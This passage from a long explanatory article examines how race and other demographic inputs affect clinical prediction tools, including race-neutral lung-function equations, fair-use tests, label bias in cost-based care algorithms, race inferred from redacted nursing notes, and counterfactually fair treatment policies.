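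Suppose the old equations predicted 3.00 litres for a White woman and 2.60 litres for a Black woman of the same age and height. A Black patient breathes out 2.25 litres, and her doctor treats anything below 80% of the predicted value as abnormal.

| Share of the gap treated as harm | Expected value | Patient's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (old race-specific equation) | 2.60 litres | 87% |
| 26% (the earlier study's estimate) | 2.70 litres | 83% |
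| 62% (new equation) | 2.85 litres | 79% |
| 100% (old White expected value) | 3.00 litres | 75% |

The patient's lungs are the same in every row, but her result is abnormal only in the last two. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, among real patients, the new equation increased by nearly 40% the number of Black people whose results showed restriction, a pattern suggesting reduced lung volume.

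An abnormal lung test may lead to earlier treatment or higher disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from firefighting. In 1978 US regulators required a race adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race-based lung function assessments* describes a call to compensate people whose disability ratings the old equations may have lowered. The sums are uncertain. According to AHCJ's *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*, the Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned published estimates of the effect on veterans' payments.

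How well the equations predict later illness or death is a poor basis for choosing between them. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately bad equation that used the same expected volume for everyone, regardless of age, sex or height. In people with or at risk of lung disease, its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the race-neutral equation and 0.604 for the race-specific one. This is probably because older people breathe out less air and die sooner, so a score that doesn't adjust the expected volume for age partly measures age.

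Patients tend to be more comfortable with race inputs than the medical societies are. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator. Only 47% were comfortable with a postal code, which developers sometimes use as a substitute. For lung function, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-neutral one. However, many respondents did not identify with the racial categories in the equations.

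### The fair use test

A demographic input may not help the group it describes. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes a "fair use" test that checks whether it does by comparing a personalised model, which receives group attributes such as age and sex, with a generic model trained without them.

Let R_g(h) be the error rate of model h for group g. The generic model is h_0, and h_g is the personalised model when it receives g as the patient's group. Fair use requires two conditions:

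- R_g(h_0) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every group g. The personalised model must be at least as accurate for each group as the generic one.
- R_g(h_g′) − R_g(h_g) ≥ 0 for every pair of groups g and g′. No group should get better predictions by reporting that it belongs to another group.

Researchers can replace the error rate with another measure, such as calibration error. Checking the conditions requires training only one extra model.

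A model can fail even when personalisation improves its overall accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients in each of two groups, and a model can use only one of two blood tests. Test 1 needs a different cut-off in each group, while Test 2 works equally well with the same cut-off in both. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Errors in Group A | Errors in Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2, same cut-off for both groups | 20 | 20 | 40 |
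| Test 1, same cut-off for both groups | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Test 1, separate cut-offs | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Without group membership, the best choice is Test 2, with 40 errors. With group membership, training selects Test 1 with separate cut-offs because this reduces the total to 30. But Group A's errors rise from 20 to 25, so R_A(h_0) − R_A(h_A) = 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the model fails the first condition. Using the generic model for Group A and the personalised model for Group B would reduce the total to 25.

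Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same problem in clinical data. They trained a model to screen for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Adding age and sex as inputs lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Age and sex both matter in this disorder, but the model added a fixed amount for each and could not represent how their effects interact.

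The researchers tested the usual design, a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, on six clinical datasets. The attributes were age and sex in five datasets, and age and HIV status in the sixth. At least one group had a statistically significant fair use violation in error rate in four datasets, in AUROC in five, and in calibration in five. Some of these violations may be due to chance, because some groups were small and the researchers used a lenient 10% significance level.

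More flexible models did not reliably solve the problem. Training a separate model for each group removed every violation in one dataset, but in another it raised the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%. Small groups often have too little data to train a separate model.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested race and sex as inputs to a model predicting death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Including them reduced test error by 1.4 percentage points overall, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race was neither Black nor White. Men in the latter group would have received more accurate predictions if they had reported any other race.

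A model can pass the test and still perform badly. In the same study, Black women gained 3.5 points from personalisation, but the model was still wrong for 55.5% of them. The test also relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, so it cannot detect label bias. If doctors underdiagnose a disease in one group, a model can pass by predicting the underdiagnosis more accurately. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend using race as an input only where there is evidence that it helps, but still collecting it to measure how well models work for each group.

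### Replacing race with measurements

If race stands in for something measurable, developers can try measuring that instead. For estimating kidney function, one candidate is cystatin C, a protein in the blood. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* describes two studies in which the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C did not depend on patients' race.

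Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, looked for similar replacements in lung-function equations. They used data on healthy adults aged 40 to 80, with 156,526 from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 3,367 from NHANES, a US national survey. They trained their models on UK Biobank data and tested them on both sources.

Sitting height was a promising candidate because people of the same standing height can have trunks of different lengths. In NHANES it accounted for 26% of the difference in lung volume between Black and White adults, beyond what standing height explained. Adding sitting height and waist circumference to a model without race reduced its average error for Black people in NHANES from 0.62 to 0.47 litres.

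The researchers then measured how much adding race changed the average error at each stage. A negative number in the table means that adding race made predictions more accurate. Each row keeps the inputs from the rows above, and all the models include age and sex.

| Inputs | Black, UK Biobank | Black, NHANES | Asian, NHANES | Hispanic, NHANES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −47.4% | −29.5% | +1.8% | +22.1% |
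| Adding sitting height | −42.6% | −20.5% | +9.3% | +23.8% |
| Adding waist circumference | −40.3% | −0.9% | +6.7% | +35.6% |
| Adding immigration status | −24.8% | −10.7% | +19.3% | +4.0% |

For Black people in NHANES, race was almost useless as an input once the model had the two body measurements. In UK Biobank, race still reduced the error by 40.3% after the same measurements were included, so they did not capture everything that race stood for. When the researchers added immigration status, race again reduced the error in NHANES, by 10.7%. Immigration status probably relates to lung function differently in Britain and the United States, so what the model learned from British data did not transfer well.

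Race also transferred badly from UK Biobank to NHANES. Including it improved predictions for Asian people in UK Biobank but worsened them at every stage in NHANES. It harmed predictions for Hispanic people even more, because UK Biobank has no Hispanic category and the model had to treat them as "Other". Measurements such as sitting height, unlike race categories, mean the same thing in both countries.

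Even a good replacement does not settle what counts as healthy. The models learned to predict the lung volumes of people without known lung disease. If some of those people had smaller lungs because of childhood poverty or pollution, an accurate model would treat the reduction as normal. Body measurements can have the same problem, since the conditions people grow up in also affect them. Shah and colleagues add that waist circumference changes over time, which makes it less suitable for defining a healthy baseline.

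This approach is harder to apply to learned representations, which may contain thousands of numbers and allow a model to infer race from other data. Developers can still add a missing measurement and check whether the race input continues to help.

### The law on demographic inputs

US law does not generally ban demographic inputs in clinical tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in federally funded health programmes. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557, and one section of that rule, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", from simple flowcharts to machine-learning models. It forbids hospitals and other covered organisations from using these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.

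The 2024 text also created two continuing duties, which took effect in May 2025. Organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those attributes, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A hospital could comply without removing the attribute, for example by checking the tool's errors in each group. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it appears not to cover a model that receives no demographic data but infers race from an X-ray. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model.

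These duties may have changed by late 2026, because HHS has been revising related rules. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under Title VI, the civil rights law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The rule stops HHS from using disparate impact, meaning unequal effects without proof of intent, to establish discrimination. This could make it harder to challenge a tool that harms one racial group through proxies for race. The rule matters less for an equation with an explicit race term, because that equation openly treats patients differently by race.

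Another October 2026 rule, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes and revises certification requirements for health software, including decision support. Hospitals have relied partly on such requirements to learn which inputs a vendor's model uses, so they should check the current text of both sets of rules.

Developers and health organisations may also face lawsuits over past adjustments. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* covers a proposed class action against the United Network for Organ Sharing. The plaintiffs claim that the network lengthened Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the kidney race adjustment. The network wants the court to dismiss the case and argues that its policy did not specify how hospitals should calculate kidney function.

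In the European Union, the main difficulty is getting permission to use the data. Data protection law gives special protection to information about health and racial or ethnic origin, but not to age or sex. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

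This exception allows a developer to use race to test a model, but it does not by itself authorise using race as a routine input for predictions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to more AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Developers need to check the amended wording and its start date before relying on the 2024 text.

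## How does bias in past care pass through a representation into a recommendation?

A model that learns from past treatment decisions also learns whom clinicians undertreated. If they gave a drug less often to Black patients who needed it, a model that predicts their decisions accurately will recommend it less often to similar Black patients. Removing race from the inputs only partly prevents this, because the record still contains proxies for race.

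This is a form of label bias, a systematic error in the recorded outcome or decision that a model learns to predict. This label may be a treatment, a diagnosis or a sum of money. Standard accuracy measures don't detect the error because they compare predictions with the same faulty label.

### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known case involves a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing support and primary care appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total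 medical costs. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of need.

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

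The two findings are compatible because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, such as difficulties with transport, work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in doctors. They estimated that if the algorithm gave the same scores to equally ill Black and white patients, the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

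Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
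| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, although none of the models used race. The researchers also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost. In the manufacturer's national data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new label reduced this excess by 84%.

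Doctors reviewed many of the patients below the automatic cut-off, but their review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

Finding a better label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares candidate labels, and tests it on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the same dataset.

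Label bias also affects which inputs are useful. An extra input normally improves a well-fitted model or leaves it unchanged, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, proved that it can make predictions worse when the label is a proxy. Let Y be a patient's true need, Y′ the recorded cost, Z the extra input and X all the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, then leaving Z out predicts Y at least as well whenever

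sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

Race could meet this condition. If doctors diagnosed Black patients less often than equally sick patients of other races, Black patients would be sicker on average than others with the same recorded diagnoses. Their care might still cost less, in which case adding race to a model that predicts cost would lower their scores even though their need is higher.

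Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care management data. One model used only current health, and the other also used race, sex, age and past costs. At every programme size, the simpler model identified more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. The simpler model left out both demographics and past costs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race.

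### Decisions and test results as labels

In treatment data, the label is often the clinician's decision. Using a mathematical model of police searches, Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that an algorithm trained to predict human decisions inherits the bias in them. The more the police favour searching one group, the more searches the algorithm predicts for that group. By the same logic, an algorithm trained on doctors' prescriptions inherits any tendency to withhold a drug from one group.

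The bias can reverse if the label is an outcome that exists only for patients selected for care, such as a test result. Suppose doctors test White patients freely but test Black patients only when they look very ill. The tested Black patients will then test positive more often than tested White patients with similar records. A model trained only on tested patients will overestimate risk for Black patients overall, and so recommend more testing for them. This happens only if doctors act on signs missing from the record and the test is equally accurate for both groups.

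Developers can reproduce bias in past testing by recording untested patients as negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes how this could lead a model to recommend diagnostic tests less often for women. For example, suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have sepsis, and doctors test 90% of the affected men but only 60% of the affected women. The data will show sepsis in 18% of men and 12% of women, and a model trained on the data will predict a lower risk for women.

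### Race in redacted nursing notes

Clinical notes can still contain information about race after developers delete explicit mentions of it. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nursing notes on 28,032 patients from a Boston hospital and 29,807 from a New York hospital, all recorded as Black or White. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". From the New York notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that indicated race.

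They then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the redacted notes. The best one combined two models that used only the individual words in a patient's notes, ignoring their order. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, and stayed above 0.7 in every hospital unit and disease group they checked.

Some of the words that best predicted race reflected differences in disease. "Sickle", "asthma" and abbreviations for high blood pressure predicted that a patient was Black. Others were cultural, such as "Baptist" for Black patients and "kosher" for White patients in New York.

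Some words in clinical notes may reflect differences in care. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" were associated with White patients, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Adam and colleagues suggest that staff may be missing damage to darker skin, but they could not confirm this from the notes alone. In New York, "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients.

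Deleting more words did not solve the problem. Without the common skin-related words, the AUROC in Boston fell from 0.83 to 0.76, and without the 25 most predictive words for each race it was still 0.73. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) similarly reports that a simple word-based classifier could predict race better than chance from machine-written clinical summaries, even though explicit mentions of race were rare in most of them.

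Doctors could not identify patients' race from redacted notes. Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten notes each, half of them about Black patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. A doctor reviewing a model's inputs would therefore be unlikely to notice that they reveal race.

This is weaker evidence that models outperform doctors at the task. The researchers had chosen four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. Its best results came from reading all of a patient's notes together.

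### A simulated treatment gap

To test whether this hidden information could affect treatment, Adam and colleagues combined the redacted Boston notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults with an invented treatment. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that made them eligible for it, so need was equal in both groups by design.

They then simulated biased doctors. With a 10-point bias, for example, 80% of eligible White patients received the treatment but only 70% of eligible Black patients did. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict these decisions from the notes and whether the patient had the condition. They tested it on patients who were not in the training data, and repeated the simulation 100 times at each level of bias.

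The model recommended the treatment less often for Black patients even though it was not given their race. A 10-point gap in the training data became a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap became one of nearly 10 points. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank because the model could not predict race perfectly.

### How much of the gap passes through

A short derivation shows how imperfect knowledge of race shrinks the gap. It is an illustration and does not come from the study. Suppose clinicians treat a share w of eligible White patients and a share w − D of eligible Black patients, and nothing else in the data affects their decisions. Let p be the probability that a patient is Black, given the data that the model receives. A calibrated model will predict a weighted average of the two treatment rates:

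(1 − p)w + p(w − D) = w − Dp

The average prediction for each group depends on the group's average p, so

gap passed on = D × (mean p for Black patients − mean p for White patients)

Let q be the Black share of eligible patients. Because p is a correct probability, its mean is E[p²]/q among Black patients and E[p(1 − p)]/(1 − q) among White patients, and its overall mean is q. Subtracting one group mean from the other gives

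gap passed on = D × Var(p) / (q(1 − q))

In the simulation, q was about 0.5. Suppose the mean of p was 0.65 for Black patients and 0.35 for White patients. If clinicians treated 80% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, the average prediction would be 80 − 30 × 0.35 = 69.5% for White patients and 80 − 30 × 0.65 = 60.5% for Black patients. The 30-point gap in treatment would become a 9-point gap in predictions, and a 10-point gap would become a 3-point gap.

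These numbers are close to the simulated results, but the comparison is loose. I chose the means of p for illustration, and the study does not specify the cut-off for a recommendation or whether the reported gap covers only eligible patients.

If race is an explicit input, p is 1 for every Black patient and 0 for every White patient, so the model reproduces the whole 30-point gap. If the data contain no information about race, p equals q for everyone and the gap disappears. But the model then predicts a 65% treatment rate for both groups, which spreads the undertreatment to White patients, and a comparison between the groups would not reveal this.

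Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested similar reasoning on medical images. In the training data, they relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. Accuracy fell significantly only in datasets where a model could predict group membership with an AUROC above 0.9, and it fell mostly for the mislabelled group. In datasets where group membership was harder to predict, the model also learned from the other group's correct labels, which offset most of the harm to the mislabelled group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports similar harm to the mislabelled group for models that outline structures in images.

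Jones and colleagues also found that biased labels affect the representation itself. Models trained on biased labels encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two.

The AUROC for predicting race can be converted into a rough estimate of the share of bias passed on. The estimates below assume two groups of equal size whose log-odds of being Black follow bell curves with the same spread. The vital signs result comes from the matched patients in *Bias in vital signs?*. The X-ray result comes from Jones and colleagues and is for distinguishing White patients from all others.

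| Data available to the model | AUROC for race | Estimated share passed on | Result of a 30-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four vital signs | 0.74 | 17% | 5 points |
| Redacted nursing notes, Boston | 0.83 | 33% | 10 points |
| Chest X-rays | 0.95 | 65% | 20 points |
| Race as an input | 1.00 | 100% | 30 points |

The share of the gap that is passed on also depends on the mix of patients. Black patients made up 10% of the original Boston notes, and at that proportion a representation with an AUROC of 0.83 would pass on only about 20% of the gap. All these estimates are for a single decision, whereas a sepsis policy makes a new decision every few hours.

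### Thresholds can hide or enlarge the gap

The derivation compares average predictions, but a clinic often has to turn each prediction into a yes or no. Suppose again that clinicians treated 80% of eligible White patients and 50% of eligible Black patients. For simplicity, suppose also that p can be only 0.77 or 0.23, and that it points to the correct race for 77% of patients in each group. The model then predicts a 57% probability of treatment for patients who seem Black from their data and 73% for those who seem White. The average gap between Black and White patients is still about 9 points.

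| Recommend treatment if the prediction is at least | White patients recommended | Black patients recommended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 65% | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

With a cut-off of 65%, the recommendations are more unequal than the clinicians' decisions were. With a cut-off of 50%, the model recommends treatment for everyone, so an audit of its recommendations would find no gap. The bias remains in the scores and could reappear in the recommendations if the clinic raised the cut-off.

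Biased labels can also distort the choice of cut-off. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a model could identify perfectly. For the manufacturer that supplied 89% of the images, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories.

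The researchers set the cut-off to give a false-positive rate of 10% on a separate validation set. When that set had correct labels, the model detected 89.8% of the dense images from the affected manufacturer, compared with 91.5% for a model trained without the label errors. When the validation set had the same errors as the training data, detection fell to 51.8%. The wrong labels made many correct detections count as false positives, so keeping the rate at 10% required a much stricter cut-off.

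Correct validation labels helped less when the errors affected a small group. For a manufacturer with only 2.7% of the images, detection fell from 92.3% to 75.0% even with a correctly labelled validation set, because the larger groups mostly determined the cut-off. The groups were based on equipment, so the exact numbers may not carry over to demographic groups.

### Undertreatment or a difference in need?

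In real data, a treatment gap may partly reflect a difference in need. Suppose clinicians treated 80% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, but the treatment was appropriate for 80% and 70%, respectively. Then 10 points of the 30-point gap would reflect need and 20 would reflect undertreatment. A model trained on the decisions cannot separate the two. Clinicians may also overtreat White patients, in which case treating Black patients at the same rate would be a mistake.

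In the emergency department study by Licoppe and colleagues, staff admitted 43.4% of White patients and 28.6% of Black patients. Adding race to a model that predicted admission raised the average predicted probability by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients. Overall AUROC hardly changed (0.838 without race and 0.839 with it).

If the model that used race matches each group's actual admission rate, the model without it reproduced about 10 points of the 15-point gap. Much of that could be legitimate, because the inputs included age, vital signs and the patient's main complaint. But they also included the urgency score that staff assigned on arrival, which could be biased. The 5 points that race added could reflect unequal treatment, or differences in illness that the other inputs missed.

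Separating these explanations requires a measure of need that does not depend on the decision under study. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results and vital signs. At the same algorithm score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, so better health could not explain their lower costs. Even these measures are incomplete, because they exist only for patients who received the tests.

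## What happens when demographics enter a learned treatment policy?

A treatment policy makes a choice at every step. Each choice changes the patient's condition, which the policy uses to make its next choice. A demographic attribute can therefore influence treatment in week 10 through what happened in week 1, even if the policy never receives the attribute as an input.

In PowerED, a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioid painkillers, a reinforcement learning algorithm chose one of three calls for each patient each week: a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call, or 20 minutes with a live counsellor. It based the choice on the pain and opioid use the patient had reported. The aim was to reduce opioid misuse while saving counsellors' time.

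*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways such a policy could treat groups unequally. It could do so directly, by using ethnicity as an input, so that two patients with the same pain score may get different calls. It could also do so indirectly, without that input. Earlier research found that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, partly for cultural reasons, although they are more sensitive to pain. A policy that treats a low score as low need would therefore give them fewer counsellor calls.

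Indirect effects can also build up over time. Suppose belonging to one group lowers the reported score by 1 point every week, and half of any gap carries over to the next week. The gap is 1 point in week 1, 1.5 in week 2 and 1.75 in week 3, and it approaches 2. Adding 1 point back to each week's score would eventually correct only half the gap. If the lower scores also led to fewer counsellor calls, the patients' real condition could diverge as well.

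### Counterfactual fairness for a sequence of decisions

A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the patient belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues proposed this criterion in 2017 for single decisions, and Wang and colleagues extended it to policies.

Let z be the patient's recorded group and z′ any other group. Let U stand for everything else that determined the patient's states and rewards so far, such as an injury or a bad week at work. If A_t(z, U) is the treatment that the policy gives at step t, the policy is counterfactually fair when

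P(A_t(z′, U) = a) = P(A_t(z, U) = a)

for every group z′, treatment a and step t. Checking this takes three steps: infer U from the patient's history, switch the group from z to z′, and work out what the states and the next decision would have been.

This calculation holds past treatments fixed. If a patient received four fewer counsellor calls in the first month because of bias, the definition takes that month as given and applies only to later decisions. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the decision must be the same under any treatment history. They chose the looser version partly because the stricter one lowers the best value a policy can reach.

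To measure how far a policy falls short, they count how often its choice changes when only the group changes. With N patients and T steps,

unfairness = max over z, z′ of (1/NT) × (number of patient-steps where A_t(z′, U) ≠ A_t(z, U))

A score of 0 means that switching the group never changes the treatment, and a score of 1 means that it always does. The score measures how much the treatment depends on the attribute, not whether either group receives good treatment.

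### Estimating each patient under every group

Wang and colleagues proved that a policy is counterfactually fair if its inputs are the patient's states under every possible group, together with past treatments and the matching rewards. These states are the same whichever group the patient belongs to, so the policy cannot base treatment on the patient's actual group.

Only one of those states appears in the records, and the method estimates the others. At the first step it moves the patient from the average of one group to the average of the other:

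s_1(z′) = s_1 − mean(S_1 | z) + mean(S_1 | z′)

For later steps, the researchers fit a model μ that predicts the average next state from the current state, the treatment and the group. The estimate is then

s_t(z′) = s_t − μ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, z) + μ(s_{t−1}(z′), a_{t−1}, z′)

The first two terms show how much the patient differed from the prediction. The last term adds that difference to the prediction for the other group, which starts from the state estimated for the previous step.

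In an invented example, Hispanic patients report an average pain score of 4 in week 1, and other patients report an average of 5. One Hispanic patient reports 5 and receives a short recorded call. For week 2, the model predicts a score of 4.5 for a Hispanic patient who started at 5, and 5.8 for a non-Hispanic patient who started at 6. The patient who received the call reports 5.5 in week 2.

| | Reported score | Estimate had she been non-Hispanic |
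|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 − 4.0 + 5.0 = 6.0 |
| Week 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 − 4.5 + 5.8 = 6.8 |

The policy's input for week 2 is the pair (5.5, 6.8). A non-Hispanic patient who reported 6.0 and then 6.8 after the same call would produce the same pair and so receive the same treatment.

The method adjusts rewards in a similar way, averaging the groups' estimates in proportion to group size. An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy from the adjusted data. When in use, the software has to store each patient's latest estimates, because the calculation for week 3 starts from 6.8.

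Whether this result is good depends on why the groups differ. If Hispanic patients under-report their pain, the two patients in the example have the same pain and should get the same call. If the reported difference is real, the method gives the same call to two people in different amounts of pain. The calculation is the same in both cases, and pain scores alone are not enough to determine which one applies.

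Wang and colleagues include age among their sensitive attributes, which may be reasonable for allocating counselling but could be dangerous for dosing a drug that the kidneys clear. A 72-year-old with weak kidneys needs a dose that suits those kidneys, whether or not age weakened them.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

The method assumes that nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the treatment and what happened next. PowerED meets this condition unusually well because an algorithm chose the calls using only recorded information. Hospital data are less likely to meet it, because doctors also respond to things they see at the bedside and never write down. The method also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state, the treatment and the group.

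The third assumption, additive noise, is that the hidden factor that makes a patient's score differ from the prediction would add the same number of points in any group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the hidden factor pushes the score in the same direction in every group. It matches patients by percentile instead of by points.

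Suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in one group, and mean 6 and standard deviation 2 in the other. A patient in the first group who scores 5 is one standard deviation above the mean. The additive method estimates 7 for the other group, while percentile matching estimates 8. The two methods agree when only the means differ.

*PyCFRL* (2025) describes a software library for the original method, which can also estimate the value and unfairness of any given policy.

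### What PowerED gained from demographic inputs

Wang and colleagues applied the method to 207 PowerED patients. The state was two weekly scores, for pain and for how much pain interfered with daily life. The reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score. They tested education, age, sex and ethnicity one at a time, with two categories each. The table gives each policy's estimated value, followed by its unfairness.

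| Attribute | Attribute as input | Attribute left out | Wang and colleagues' method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 57.09; 0.44 | 57.01; 0.10 | 57.05; 0.06 | 56.61; 0 |
| Age | 57.29; 0.59 | 57.21; 0.10 | 57.11; 0.08 | 56.66; 0 |
| Sex | 57.20; 0.61 | 56.96; 0.08 | 56.95; 0.07 | 56.53; 0 |
| Ethnicity | 56.87; 0.39 | 57.00; 0.21 | 56.93; 0.16 | 56.54; 0 |

When sex was an input, changing the patient's sex would have changed the policy's chosen action in 61% of patient-weeks. Leaving sex out reduced this to 8% but lowered the estimated value by 0.24. The estimated value was higher without ethnicity as an input.

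None of these differences in value is convincing. The largest gain from any demographic input was 0.24, for sex, while the spread reported for each value across ten repetitions ranged from 0.18 to 0.51. The gain for sex would also be tiny in practice, at about 0.02 points a week on the opioid risk score. This is because the researchers discounted each week's reward by a factor of 0.9, so a constant weekly reward adds up to ten times its size over an unlimited period.

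Choosing calls at random scored only 0.67 below the policy that used sex. If the three calls have nearly equal estimated values, a slight change in the inputs can alter which one ranks highest. This may be why including sex changed so many choices but added so little value. However, policies with demographic inputs tended to favour younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients.

Most of the improvement in fairness came from leaving the attribute out. The full method lowered unfairness further, from 0.08 to 0.07 for sex and from 0.21 to 0.16 for ethnicity. The larger drop for ethnicity suggests that the pain scores were a stronger proxy for ethnicity than for sex. A state with only two scores can carry little information about either attribute. In simulations, leaving the attribute out worked less well as its effect on the state grew, and the full method kept unfairness lower.

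The unfairness scores are estimates too, because nobody can observe the same patient in another group. Wang and colleagues trained a simulator to generate the missing data and kept only about 41 patients for testing. The simulator produces each state by adding random noise to a predicted average, so the test largely builds in the assumption the method depends on.

### Equal recommendations or equal benefit

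The PowerED values are averages over all patients, so they do not show who benefits. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, separate two goals. Action fairness requires recommendations to be statistically independent of the attribute, which is demographic parity applied to treatment. Value fairness concerns the benefit that each group gets. If V_s is the average benefit in group s, they define two versions:

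- Envy-free fairness: |V_s − V_s′| ≤ α for every pair of groups, where α is the largest gap that the decision-maker accepts.
- Max-min fairness: choose the policy that makes the smallest V_s as large as possible.

FairPol first learns a representation from the non-sensitive inputs. One network predicts the outcome from this representation, and another predicts the sensitive attribute. The encoder is trained to improve the first prediction and worsen the second, until the second network can do no better than give every group the same probability. A policy is then trained on the representation, optionally with a value fairness goal. The method covers a single yes-or-no decision, so it does not address effects that build up over time.

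Frauen and colleagues tested FairPol on data from the Oregon health insurance experiment, which in 2008 offered Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, to around 30,000 uninsured adults. The policy recommends who should receive Medicaid to reduce their medical costs. The last column gives the correlation between the recommendation and gender.

| Policy | Value for men | Value for women | Correlation with gender |
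|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.101 | 0.165 | 0.129 |
| Action fairness only | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| With envy-free fairness | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| With max-min fairness | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

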